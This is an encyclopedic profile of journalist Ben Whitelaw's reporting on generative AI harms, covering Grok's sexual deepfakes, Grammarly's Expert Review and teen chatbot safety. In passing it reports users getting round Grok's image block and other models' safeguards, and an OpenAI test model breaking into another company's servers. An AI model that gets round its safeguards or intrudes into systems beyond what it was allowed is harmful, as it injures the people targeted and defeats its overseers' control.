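# Ben Whitelaw's reporting on trust and safety for generative AI products

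## Who Ben Whitelaw is and how he covers AI products

Ben Whitelaw is a British journalist who covers how internet companies decide what people may post, see and, more recently, generate with their products. He founded and edits the weekly newsletter Everything in Moderation, and hosts the weekly podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech with Mike Masnick, founder of the American technology site Techdirt. He does little investigation of his own for either. Most weeks he picks stories that other outlets have broken, explains them to people who work in the field, and adds his opinion, often in a single sentence. In almost every item, readers therefore have to separate what happened, who reported it and what Whitelaw thinks.

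### From newspaper comments to a newsletter

Whitelaw studied English literature at Birmingham and then attended City University. He reported on health and the government's use of IT at the Guardian, and he founded Wannabe Hacks, a site for young people trying to get into journalism. He also spent seven years at The Times and The Sunday Times, ending as head of audience development, and left in 2018. When Community Signal interviewed him in early 2019 for *The Role of Credibility in Community Management*, he was working for the Engaged Journalism Accelerator, a $1.7 million programme for European newsrooms that involve their readers in reporting, and writing the newsletter alongside. He now also works at FT Strategies, whose staff profile, *Ben Whitelaw*, describes him as a consultant who helps publishers with digital growth.

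Whitelaw became interested in moderation while handling reader comments at The Times. Brexit columns drew as many as 1,200 comments each, some as long as short articles. On some days there were 25 to 30 percent more comments than before the referendum, and there was little room to add staff. Some commenters went to great lengths to attack each other. His team invited a few of the most prolific into the newsroom to meet the politics reporters, partly hoping to influence how they behaved online. He told Community Signal that he started writing about moderation because he had watched "this unsexy idea of people saying yes and no to content" become one of the internet's central arguments. Asked whether companies or governments should set the rules, he said he was undecided.

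### The newsletter and the podcast

The newsletter sorts the week's news under four headings: Policies (laws and regulation), Products (features and technology), Platforms (what particular services do with their rules) and People (those who do or influence the work). Whitelaw's weekly edition is now called Week in Review. In *How to moderate 100m daily users, Meta over-enforcement claims*, he introduces it as news and analysis about platform policy, content moderation and internet regulation.

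Other people write under the same brand, and their opinions are not his. IQPC, a conference organiser, credits the companion newsletter T&S Insider to Alice Hunsberger, a trust and safety executive who used to work at the dating apps Grindr and OkCupid. A third newsletter, The Regulatory Brief, belongs to Owen Bennett, until recently head of international online safety at the British regulator Ofcom. Whitelaw announced it on 30 November 2026 above an interview in which Bennett gives the first phase of European and British enforcement six out of ten.

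The readership is small and specialised. Whitelaw counted more than 1,900 subscribers in September 2023. An undated podcast profile, *Ben Whitelaw*, gives a figure of more than 2,200, many of them in trust and safety jobs at companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. A copy of one 2023 edition is also on the website of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

Ctrl-Alt-Speech began when Hunsberger introduced Whitelaw to Masnick over drinks at TrustCon 2023, the field's trade conference, as Whitelaw recalled in the show's *Live at TrustCon 2024* (2024). Each episode covers one or two stories at length and others more briefly, often with a guest from the industry.

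That live episode is fairly typical of the podcast's discussions. Masnick brought up a Reuters report about moderation vendors caught in the global outage caused by a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked whether trust and safety could develop its own single point of failure. Hunsberger thought the more immediate danger was that young vendors would go out of business. Dona Bellow of Reddit doubted that a platform could hand all its safety work to one supplier. Whitelaw doubted that anyone could produce a market share figure for a trust and safety vendor. CrowdStrike's share, which he put at 18 percent, was known because research firms track the security market. Attributing the whole discussion to "the podcast" would obscure the differences between these three positions.

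AI has become more central to Ctrl-Alt-Speech. The episode *We've Hit Grok Bottom* took its title from the scandal over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot on X. In November 2026 Whitelaw presented *When The Chips Are Down* with Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former communications head at Google DeepMind. Their topics included the Paris Call for AI safety and security, New York's AI safety law and Australia's plan to make companies report AI breaches. An extended version for paying supporters covered an assessment of how far Anthropic has automated its own AI research.

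Most of the evidence for Whitelaw's views on AI products comes from software-generated podcast transcripts, which contain errors in names. In the transcript of the 2024 recording, for example, the sponsor TaskUs appears once as "TaskDust", and Techdirt appears as "Tector". The example of his written method below is edition #215 of the newsletter.

### The vocabulary, and what generative AI does to it

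Trust and safety refers to the work a company does to limit abuse of its products and harm to users, and to the teams that do it. The field employs thousands of people worldwide, according to Project Liberty's *5 insights on the future of Trust & Safety* (2024), and much of their work is invisible to the public. The best-known part is content moderation, or deciding which posts, images or messages to allow, restrict or remove.

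Several terms in Whitelaw's AI coverage concern images. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, including images made by AI. A nudify tool is software that alters a photograph to make a clothed person appear undressed. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that sexualise children or show their abuse, whether produced by a camera or an AI model.

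A companion chatbot is built for ongoing personal conversation, often in the voice of a character, as on Character.AI. Age assurance is any method of estimating or checking a user's age.

Two laws come up constantly in Whitelaw's coverage. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which Ofcom enforces, requires online services to manage illegal content and risks to children. The EU's Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms, and the European Commission enforces it against the largest ones. By late 2026 the Commission had used it to fine two Chinese online marketplaces and X, which is challenging the decision against it.

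Most of this vocabulary developed around one sequence of events. A user uploads a picture, other users see it, one of them reports it or a classifier (software that sorts content into categories) flags it, and a moderator leaves it up or takes it down. Chatbots and image generators don't follow that sequence. The picture doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and then perhaps only that person sees it, so there may be no post to take down and nobody to report it. Deleting the result achieves little if the user has saved a copy or can ask again.

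So the safeguard has to act on the request or on the model's output. A company can refuse the request before the model produces anything, though a filter that reads only the wording will miss a harmful request in innocent language. It can also inspect the output before showing it, which catches more but requires checking everything the model makes. Another option is to intervene with the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, a statement of 16 November 2026, announced a tool for detecting CSAM, together with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. If the user posts the output on a social network, ordinary moderation begins again there, possibly at a different company with no say in how the model behaved.

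The law has a similar problem. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), the Act applies, among others, to "user-to-user services" on which people post and share user-generated content. A private exchange with a chatbot has only one user. In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction after Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, wrongly tied two publishers to scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own content. The news site The Decoder reported the ruling, and Glyn Moody discussed it in July 2026 in a post under Techdirt's *trust* tag. A company treated as the author of its product's output cannot easily claim that it merely hosted that output. But this was one regional court ruling on false statements about businesses, so it settles little about deepfakes or teenagers' conversations.

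Whitelaw is cautious about claiming a legal gap. In the introduction to the interview *Owen Bennett on online safety enforcement in 2026 and what comes next*, Whitelaw (2026) wrote that there were "serious questions" about how existing regulation would handle the major AI companies' products. The firmer claim in the article's summary line, that chatbots will need new laws, summarizes what Bennett says.

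### Edition #215, item by item

The edition of 8 September 2023, *UK safety bill "not technically feasible", ActiveFence acquires rival*, shows how Whitelaw organises a week's news. He opens by looking for a link between the two main stories and settles on "realisation". The British government was realising that its plans might exceed what technology could do, and for two trust and safety start-ups the realisation was "literal", because an acquisition joined them. The link is more or less a pun, but readers can see from it which two stories he ranks highest.

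Whitelaw covers the Online Safety Bill under Policies, weeks before it became law. The Financial Times had reported a junior minister's comments in the House of Lords, which seemed to concede that the technology for scanning encrypted messages did not yet exist. Whitelaw summarises that report and reminds readers that secure messaging services had threatened to leave the UK. He notes that privacy advocates saw a win, while others doubted both what the minister had meant and whether it would change the law. He then points readers to a thread in which Pat Walshe, who posts as Privacy Matters, compared the government's July statements with the new ones. Whitelaw says only that the comparison shows why both sides were claiming victory, and doesn't say which was right. He closes with an FT reader's joke about the government opening and scanning everyone's letters, which perhaps hints at his sympathies.

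The main Products story is the purchase of Spectrum Labs, which made AI models for finding harmful content, by ActiveFence, a rival that sells software for the same purpose. Whitelaw takes the facts from the press release and attributes to it the claim that this was the largest deal the trust and safety industry had seen. He names some of ActiveFence's customers (Riot Games, Grindr and Match Group) and notes that the company would also take over Spectrum's professional community of more than 850 members. He cites Ingrid Lunden's view in TechCrunch that the deal is typical of a maturing market, and adds that he "wouldn't be surprised" if more of the smaller firms "found new homes in the next 12-18 months".

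Whitelaw's forecast is sensible but hard to check, because he names no firms and gives no number. His remark at TrustCon the following year that nobody was mapping this market properly suggests one reason why. Hunsberger's comments on the same stage gave the forecast some support, since she described many vendors as unprofitable start-ups that relied on investors' money. But she was worried about firms folding, which is different from firms finding a new home.

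The lighter items follow the same pattern in less detail. In the Platforms section, Whitelaw reports that the dating app Bumble had rewritten its community guidelines, and he finds it interesting that the company now classed not turning up for a date as bullying and abusive conduct. In a section of social media posts, he quotes Will Partin, who worked on hate speech at YouTube, joking that X's Community Notes had become another way to mock people. Whitelaw goes further, writing that Elon Musk had ruined what could have been a good thing.

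Below the stories he discusses, Whitelaw lists twelve more without comment, giving only the headline and outlet. They range from a study of hate speech and advertising to a piece on alcohol deliveries. A link in the newsletter therefore shows that he thought a story was worth his readers' time, but not that he agreed with it. The edition contains little about generative AI, mainly in the People section's coverage of Richard Mathenge, a former worker at the outsourcing firm Sama who had helped train the model behind ChatGPT.

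### Who pays

Readers pay for part of the newsletter. Membership cost less than $2 a week in both 2023 and November 2026, and Whitelaw told readers in edition #215 that the publication would have folded without its members. Sponsors also pay, including Resolver, which sells trust and safety intelligence and supports The Regulatory Brief.

Ctrl-Alt-Speech has supporters on the subscription site Patreon, who get longer episodes and, according to the October 2026 episode *A Midterm Night's Dream*, can submit stories. The podcast also has many sponsors. Its home page lists TaskUs and Concentrix, which supply moderation staff to other companies; the moderation vendors WebPurify and Modulate; Resolver; the chat platform Discord; the child-protection organisation Thorn; and the technology trade association CCIA. Some sponsorships include an interview. The 2024 live episode, for example, ended with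 Masnick talking to a TaskUs vice president. That episode also credited the Future of Online Trust & Safety Fund, which pools money from several donors for charitable work to build up the field, but the current home page does not list it.

This closeness gives Whitelaw access that a general technology reporter would struggle to get. People who have run safety teams come on the programme to explain why a rule that looks simple is hard to apply, and his readers can correct him. In July 2026 he and Masnick recorded at TrustCon again, with Zoe Darme, a trust director at Google, on the panel. According to the episode list under Techdirt's *trustcon* tag, one subject was an OpenAI test model that had broken into another company's servers. Darme could bring an insider's knowledge to that story, but she also worked for one of OpenAI's main competitors.

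Vendors gain when companies buy more moderation, and outsourcing firms have an interest in how journalists describe the treatment of moderators. A writer who depends on money from both might go easier on them or favour remedies they sell. Sympathy alone could have the same effect. At TrustCon in 2026, Whitelaw joined Yoel Roth, head of trust and safety at Match Group, and the child-safety adviser Vaishnavi J for Safe Space's *TrustCon Roundtable*. They discussed how the field could tell its story more effectively, which is a question for the field's advocates at least as much as for a reporter who covers it.

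Edition #215 gives a small example of how closely Whitelaw's readers and subjects overlap. Just below the item on the sale of Spectrum Labs, an appeal for new members quotes a reader called Justin, who considers every edition must-read content for people in trust and safety. The podcast profile attributes the same phrase to Justin Davis, chief executive of Spectrum Labs. This is no evidence that the praise affected the item, which is short and mostly factual, but a reader in 2023 could not have made the connection from the first name alone. Sponsorship has not kept Discord out of the headlines either, and edition #328 described the company as pleading for forgiveness.

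## Grok, sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material

Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had also acquired X by the time of these events. One version runs inside X, where users can send it questions or requests and everyone can see the answers. Whitelaw and Masnick had already covered Grok six months before the sexual images, for different reasons.

### July 2025: Hitler, and Meta's false accusations

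On Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Move Fast and Mistake Things* (10 July 2025), Masnick recounted how Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and the company had edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user question. Grok then began praising Hitler, producing antisemitic abuse and calling itself "MechaHitler", until the company took it down and said it was correcting mistakes. Masnick concluded that every AI system has biases, and that whoever controls a centralised system can adjust them.

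Whitelaw thought people were learning that chatbots aren't neutral, just as they had once expected social media platforms to be neutral and found they weren't, but that it was happening faster this time. He also saw a move towards "AI output liability", his term for pressure on companies to answer for what their systems produce. He gave an example from the Financial Times report, in which Turkish courts had blocked some of Grok's output for insulting President Erdoğan. The example is awkward because it shows how a government could use such liability to silence critics, and Whitelaw's sarcastic praise of Erdoğan suggests he noticed this.

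The same episode covered mistakes in detecting child abuse material. The BBC had heard from about a hundred people who said that Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and closed their accounts. Some lost business accounts they relied on for income. Around 27,000 people had signed a petition about Meta's AI moderation, and Whitelaw said he had seen nothing on this scale since he began covering the field in 2018. Masnick thought it was inevitable, because each newspaper story about missed abuse material pushes Meta to tighten its filters, and tighter filters catch more innocent people.

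Whitelaw asked whether Meta also passed the details of wrongly suspended users to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives companies' CSAM reports. Masnick thought it likely but wasn't sure. He also brought up AI-generated material. He said reports of it are serious, but there may be no child to rescue, and investigators have to work out which reports involve a real child. False accusations take up the same investigators' time. Whitelaw had some hope for Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge moderation decisions cheaply before an out-of-court body, though its rulings don't bind the platform.

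### How the image scandal unfolded

In late 2025 X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users generating images of children from a picture and a few words, undressing them, placing them in sexualised positions and sometimes showing them being physically harmed. Masnick, who gave most of the factual account on Ctrl-Alt-Speech on 15 January 2026, said the trend started with performers on the subscription site OnlyFans, who asked Grok to put them in bikinis to promote themselves. Whitelaw had not known this. Other users then did the same to women without their consent, and sometimes to minors.

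Musk at first treated the issue as a joke and posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. There was then a false report that Grok, or X, had apologised. A user had prompted Grok to write an apology, and it wrote a heartfelt one. Another user asked for a sneering refusal to apologise and got that as well. Masnick argued that neither text revealed what the company intended.

X's first real change was to let only paying subscribers generate images of people. Masnick objected that this turned a way of making non-consensual intimate imagery into a premium feature, and Whitelaw agreed. On 14 January X announced a block on such images of real people. The Verge then reported, in a headline on the episode's reading list, that "of course" Grok had not stopped undressing people. Masnick had heard mixed reports about whether the block worked, including from people who had got round it.

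According to Ofcom (2026), the British regulator had contacted X on 5 January to ask how these images had spread so widely. A week later it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. When X announced its block, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures but kept the investigation going.

Nobody has an exact count of the images. Vergnolle, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X. She doesn't explain how the group reached that number, so it is safer to treat it as an indication of scale. Masnick cited a few studies that found hundreds of people digitally undressing others within one five-minute period. Those findings show the pace at one moment and can't reliably be extrapolated to several weeks.

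### What the hosts said on 15 January

Whitelaw opened the episode by saying that a well-known journalist on the trust and safety beat had asked him that week why the previous episode had left out Grok. The journalist had expected the show to "go big" on the story, which had been running for nearly two weeks. Whitelaw didn't explain the omission, but said that, luckily, the past seven days had given them plenty to discuss. The show first covered the story after Ofcom had opened its case.

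Whitelaw spoke mainly about the people affected. He said other users had posted pictures of thousands of women and asked Grok to nudify them. Drawing on interviews he had read, he asked listeners to imagine waking up to find such an image of themselves online, viewed a huge number of times, and getting messages from strangers asking whether they knew about it. He also mentioned ordinary X users who came across the images in their feeds without looking for them, a group that most accounts leave out.

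Masnick turned that second point into an argument about design. He said users could get similar pictures from other companies' models, though those had stronger safeguards and users often had to trick them. On X, however, Grok's output was public and an algorithm recommended it, and users had started competing to push the images further. He considered this worse than someone doing the same thing alone in ChatGPT, which he also thought was bad.

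The public feed also matters legally, because the Online Safety Act focuses on content that users share with each other. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom is therefore investigating X, the social network.

The hosts also discussed Washington's reaction. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, had said that no option was off the table if Britain went ahead, and described the investigation as censorship of conservative views. Masnick has long criticised both Ofcom and European internet regulation, but he could not see what an inquiry into digitally removing people's clothes had to do with political speech. He pointed out that the US Senate had just voted unanimously for a bill letting victims of such images sue, and that the United States had itself legislated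 to ban TikTok. Whitelaw wondered whether Musk had asked his friend Donald Trump for help. Masnick doubted it and guessed that the State Department had acted by reflex.

Asked what would happen next, Masnick assumed that the investigations would continue and that there might be a fine, after which the process would repeat. Whitelaw was more doubtful and wondered whether Musk would have to pay anything or would "get away with it", because regulators had enforced so little. The European Commission's fine on X in 2025 was one of only a handful of penalties. Ofcom had fined a group of small pornography sites in December (about £1 million, he thought), and the operator reportedly hadn't known about it. He thought that in 2026 regulators would have to use the powers they had acquired the year before.

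### Whether the user or the tool is to blame

X first defended itself by saying that users were responsible for what they prompted Grok to make. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the company's Safety account warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that xAI acted on this warning in July by suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

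This defence has some merit. A user chose a photograph of a particular woman or child and asked Grok for the image, and it would be strange to excuse that person because a machine made it. A general image editor also has legitimate uses, and no filter will stop every determined user.

But the company may be guilty as well as the user. xAI decided what Grok would refuse, and X decided that the results would appear in public. If other chatbots resisted the same requests better, as Masnick said, the outcome depended partly on xAI's choices. The January block also suggests this, since the company could evidently change what the tool did once it wanted to. Vergnolle goes further and argues that Grok lacked safeguards because the company had removed them or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess.

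Virginia and Oregon made versions of this reply in court when they sued Musk's AI companies in November 2026. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes their claims. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards against sexual imagery made without consent, including CSAM. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. This second claim is more ambitious because it doesn't depend on what the companies promised. It is also close to the output liability that Whitelaw discussed in July 2025. No court has ruled on either claim.

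### France and Apple

By February 2026, prosecutors had raided X's offices in Paris. In *C'est la Vile Content*, the 5 February episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Whitelaw explained that the French investigation had begun with X's algorithms and had since widened to non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM. The same week, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into how the companies had used personal data to make the images.

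Whitelaw described a "patchwork" of regulators, some pursuing X and some xAI. He thought Europe was the only bloc with the size and the "guts" to take on the platforms, but he worried that it was splintering. France was raiding offices, Brussels was using the Digital Services Act, and Spain had announced an alliance with five unnamed countries to enforce social media rules faster. Masnick was much less comfortable with the raid. He could understand it if prosecutors were looking for evidence about CSAM, but he thought outsiders didn't have enough information to tell, and he was wary of people cheering. He also feared that Musk's mockery of every inquiry would provoke harsher speech laws that affected everyone else. Whitelaw conceded that they couldn't know what the raid meant, but he suspected that either the raid or a hostile congressional report on European "censorship", published that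 week, had been timed to coincide with the other.

Apple had meanwhile been applying pressure privately. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a letter that came to light in April. Apple had found both X and Grok in breach of its App Store rules and demanded a content moderation plan. It rejected xAI's first fix, warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI made further changes, and approved a later version. Three US senators had urged Apple and Google in January to pull the apps, and their request apparently prompted the disclosure.

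MacRumors credits Apple with instigating Grok's changes. I would treat that claim with caution because it rests on Apple's own letter, and several governments were also pressing X. Still, the threat is relevant to Whitelaw's question about enforcement, because Apple could cut Grok off from iPhone users without a court order or a provisional finding. Apple made no public comment at the time, so outsiders could not judge what standard it was applying. Some of Grok's changes were also easy to bypass.

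### Enforcement by December 2026

Ofcom has neither found against X nor fined it over Grok, nearly eleven months after opening its case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open. Before it can impose a penalty, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice setting out its evidence, let X respond and then reach a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

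In October Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that accounts without a verified adult age could, under certain conditions, still reach age-restricted pornography on X. This problem was not directly connected to the Grok reports. X fixed it when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had met them. It continued the part of the case about illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, and promised another update before the end of the year.

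The Commission's investigation of Grok has no outcome either. Vergnolle argues that X should have seen the problem coming, since the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services. None of the three annual reports X has filed lists Grok as a risk, and one rates the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X or a related system. An EU ban on AI nudify tools took effect in the week she wrote, and she asks whether Europe needs another rule when it has not finished enforcing the existing one.

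The one large European fine on X, €120 million in late 2025, was for matters unrelated to Grok, such as blue checkmarks that the Commission considered deceptive. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to the fine in the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Although it was challenging the fine, X had offered to correct the infringements, and the Commission accepted its measures in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

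The best evidence on whether fined companies pay is a letter to a House of Lords committee from Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom. Griffiths (2026) reported in *Online Safety Act* that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, to 11 providers. Two of them had paid a total of £135,000, under 2 percent of the amount fined, so Whitelaw's suspicion about the pornography sites was, if anything, too mild.

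It is weaker as an argument about Musk. Most of the companies Ofcom has fined are small and based abroad, and some have arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, because they usually have UK assets that bailiffs can seize. We can therefore infer little about how X would respond to a fine from tiny sites that ignore theirs. So far, the doubt with X has been whether a regulator would issue a fine over Grok at all.

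Counting payments also misses the changes that services make in response to enforcement. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, nearly all of it for having no age checks, and the site introduced them. X fixed its age gate without any finding against it. Users get a safer service sooner this way, but a company may learn that it can wait for a complaint, fix the fault and avoid a ruling on its past conduct.

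Griffiths describes a related weakness in Ofcom's strongest power, which is to ask a court to cut off a service's payments or advertising or to block it in the UK. Ofcom can start that process only while a breach is continuing, and can't do so merely because a company refuses to pay. He suggests that Parliament change both rules. Ofcom has also been adding duties, and on 9 September Ofcom (2026) told technology firms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

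American courts have ruled on procedure but have not decided who is liable. Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualised images took effect on 1 August, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Musk's company, xAI, asked a federal court to block the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September, although the Justice Department supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

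A group of women are bringing a proposed class action against xAI in California over sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge declined to pause the case or send it to Texas. Whitelaw had framed the question as one for regulators, but private claims and action by state attorneys general may well lead to a judgment on Grok first.

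Whitelaw's doubt that Musk would pay a regulator's fine over these images has held up through early December. Ofcom could still change that with its next update.

### Grammarly and the borrowed names

In March 2026, the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Writing Some Wrongs* discussed a milder case of an AI product using real people's identities. The previous August, the writing assistant Grammarly had launched an "Expert Review" feature that offered advice as if from named writers, including Stephen King and the technology journalists Casey Newton, Kara Swisher and Julia Angwin. Masnick said the company appeared not to have asked any of them. Grammarly told Newton that writers who objected could opt out by email, but they would first have to find out that the feature used their names. The company shut it down on 11 March after public criticism, and Angwin filed a proposed class action at about the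 same time.

Masnick, who defends training AI on published work, thought the lawsuit made sense. It relies on publicity rights, the state laws against using a person's name to suggest an endorsement they never gave. He said Grammarly could easily have asked the writers and offered them a little money. Whitelaw suggested a product based on this idea. Grammarly would pay Newton to explain how he edits, then train a small model on his explanation. Users would get something useful, and Newton would be paid for a skill he had spent years acquiring.

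More broadly, Whitelaw complained that many of the features AI companies release are "shitty" and thoughtless, in safety and other respects. He suspected that product designers lack the instincts of trust and safety staff and don't consider who else a feature might affect, though he said he would like to hear their view. Carelessness might explain the launch of Grok's image editor, but it can't explain why X first responded to the abuse by reserving the feature for paying customers.

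He compared Grammarly with X's sale of blue checkmarks, since both leave people unsure who is speaking, and found it ironic that a company would use human reputations to make machine-written advice credible. The consent problem resembles the one with Grok's images, though a misused byline does far less harm than a sexual deepfake. The writers also had large audiences and could complain under their own names, while the women suing xAI feared retaliation if they did so. In July a judge found that fear reasonable and let the women proceed under pseudonyms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

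## Chatbots and teenagers: Character.AI and ChatGPT

The lawsuits over companion chatbots and ChatGPT concern harm to users, often teenagers who talked to the chatbot alone, whereas Grok's images mostly harmed people who had never asked it for anything.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after becoming infatuated with a persona on Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to AI characters. His family's lawsuit was the first of its kind. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025) dates it to October 2024. In September 2025 the parents of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta also sued Character.AI. They allege that she began confiding in a chatbot after feeling isolated by her friends, and that it encouraged her to depend on it without directing her to real help, according to Slashdot's *Another Lawsuit Blames an AI Company of Complicity In a Teenager's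 Suicide*. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI and say ChatGPT became his "closest confidant" (Nolan, 2025).

Meetali Jain, the lawyer behind the first of these cases, has since heard from hundreds of people who blame chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026). We can't work out a rate of harm from that number, because people who are happy with a chatbot have no reason to contact her.

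Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested several chatbots as under-18 users and objected to many of the answers. In September 2025 its representative told a Senate committee that the products posed "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers (written testimony, Torney 2025).

### Character.AI shuts out under-18s

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day and keep lowering the limit, according to the summary of its statement in MLex (2025). Teenagers could still make videos and other content with the characters. The company also promised to introduce age assurance and fund a nonprofit AI safety lab.

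Whitelaw and Masnick discussed the announcement the next day in the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Chat Bot Your Tongue?* The speed surprised Whitelaw. He said platforms usually announce a change a month or two ahead, but the two-hour limit applied immediately and the full ban was only weeks away. Common Sense Media's research had been public for some time, so he thought something else must have prompted the company to act. He suggested legal advice, or some other internal change that had made a ban the "least worst option".

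Whitelaw inferred this from the timing and offered no inside information. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) drew much the same conclusion, and Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators in its own statement. The company carried out the ban quickly once it had announced it, but the announcement came a year after the Setzer family sued. Masnick suspected that the company had also weighed the commercial damage of losing its youngest users against that of another year of bad headlines.

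Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told The Verge that about 10 percent of users were under 18. Whitelaw had expected a higher share on a service where people talk to characters from books, films and television, and Masnick would have guessed around 20 percent. Whitelaw added that nobody can know the figure without age assurance.

Whitelaw was right to be suspicious. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* that fewer than 10 percent of about 20 million monthly users, or up to 2 million people, described themselves as under 18. A 15-year-old who entered a false birth date counts as an adult and can keep chatting after the ban unless the new age check catches the lie. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)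 reports immediate questions about how the company would verify ages.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI changed its model and kept teenagers on the service. In early September 2025 it promised stronger protections for them and said it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 27 October it published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company had written guides defining good and bad answers to users in distress, had clinicians review them, and used them to train and score the model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's responses or advising on the approach.

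| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in failing answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Drop in undesired answers as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
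| Automated score on deliberately hard conversations, previous GPT-5 and update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The Decoder calculated that 0.07 percent of about 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. Adding the three groups together would count some people twice, because one user can show more than one kind of sign.

These are rough estimates. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than ill ones, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. An answer counts as good if it follows OpenAI's guides, so the scores don't measure what happened to the user afterwards or whether ChatGPT had made the distress better or worse. OpenAI gives no breakdown by age, so we can't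 tell from the post how many of these users were teenagers, although teenagers' deaths had prompted much of the pressure on the company.

Whitelaw misread one of the figures. He told listeners that the model now responded as it should in 65 to 80 percent of cases, which would mean it failed distressed users at least 20 percent of the time. The range is the drop in failing answers. If 10 answers in 100 had failed before, a 65 percent drop would leave 3.5 in 100. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for real conversations, so outsiders can't calculate how many bad answers remain.

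Whitelaw was still impressed by the post. He told listeners to be a little sceptical, but he thought its detail suggested that OpenAI was thinking carefully, and he later described the company's approach as "radical transparency". That seems generous, since OpenAI was reporting on its own product by its own standard. He was more persuasive on why OpenAI had published at all. He credited lawsuits, research and press coverage, even coverage that was "not always spot on", with forcing the company to be more open when no regulation required it. He also accepted that a tiny percentage of a huge user base is a lot of people, and that critics could fairly ask whether those people were getting the right help.

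Masnick argued for going easier on companies that publish such data. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research showing that Instagram made some girls feel worse about their bodies. Masnick said other companies then cut back their own research, because a company that studies a harm can later be accused of having known about it. By his argument, attacking OpenAI over the 1.2 million figure could lead companies to stop collecting such data.

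### Prohibition and the glass of wine

Masnick didn't fault Character.AI for its ban, but he doubted that it would help. He asked whether people shut out at 16 and 17 would suddenly know how to use a companion chatbot well when they turned 18. Plenty of adults find it useful to have something to talk to, he said, so teenagers should learn to use chatbots safely. He compared the ban to Prohibition, "just say no" drug campaigns and abstinence education, which he thinks reassure adults without preparing children.

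Whitelaw's answer came from a conversation with a friend. British parents, he said, may give a teenager a glass of wine with dinner so that at 18 the teenager is used to alcohol and doesn't go out and drink three litres of vodka. He thought the internet had no equivalent. Parents get a control panel that only they can open, and they can adjust it without talking to the child.

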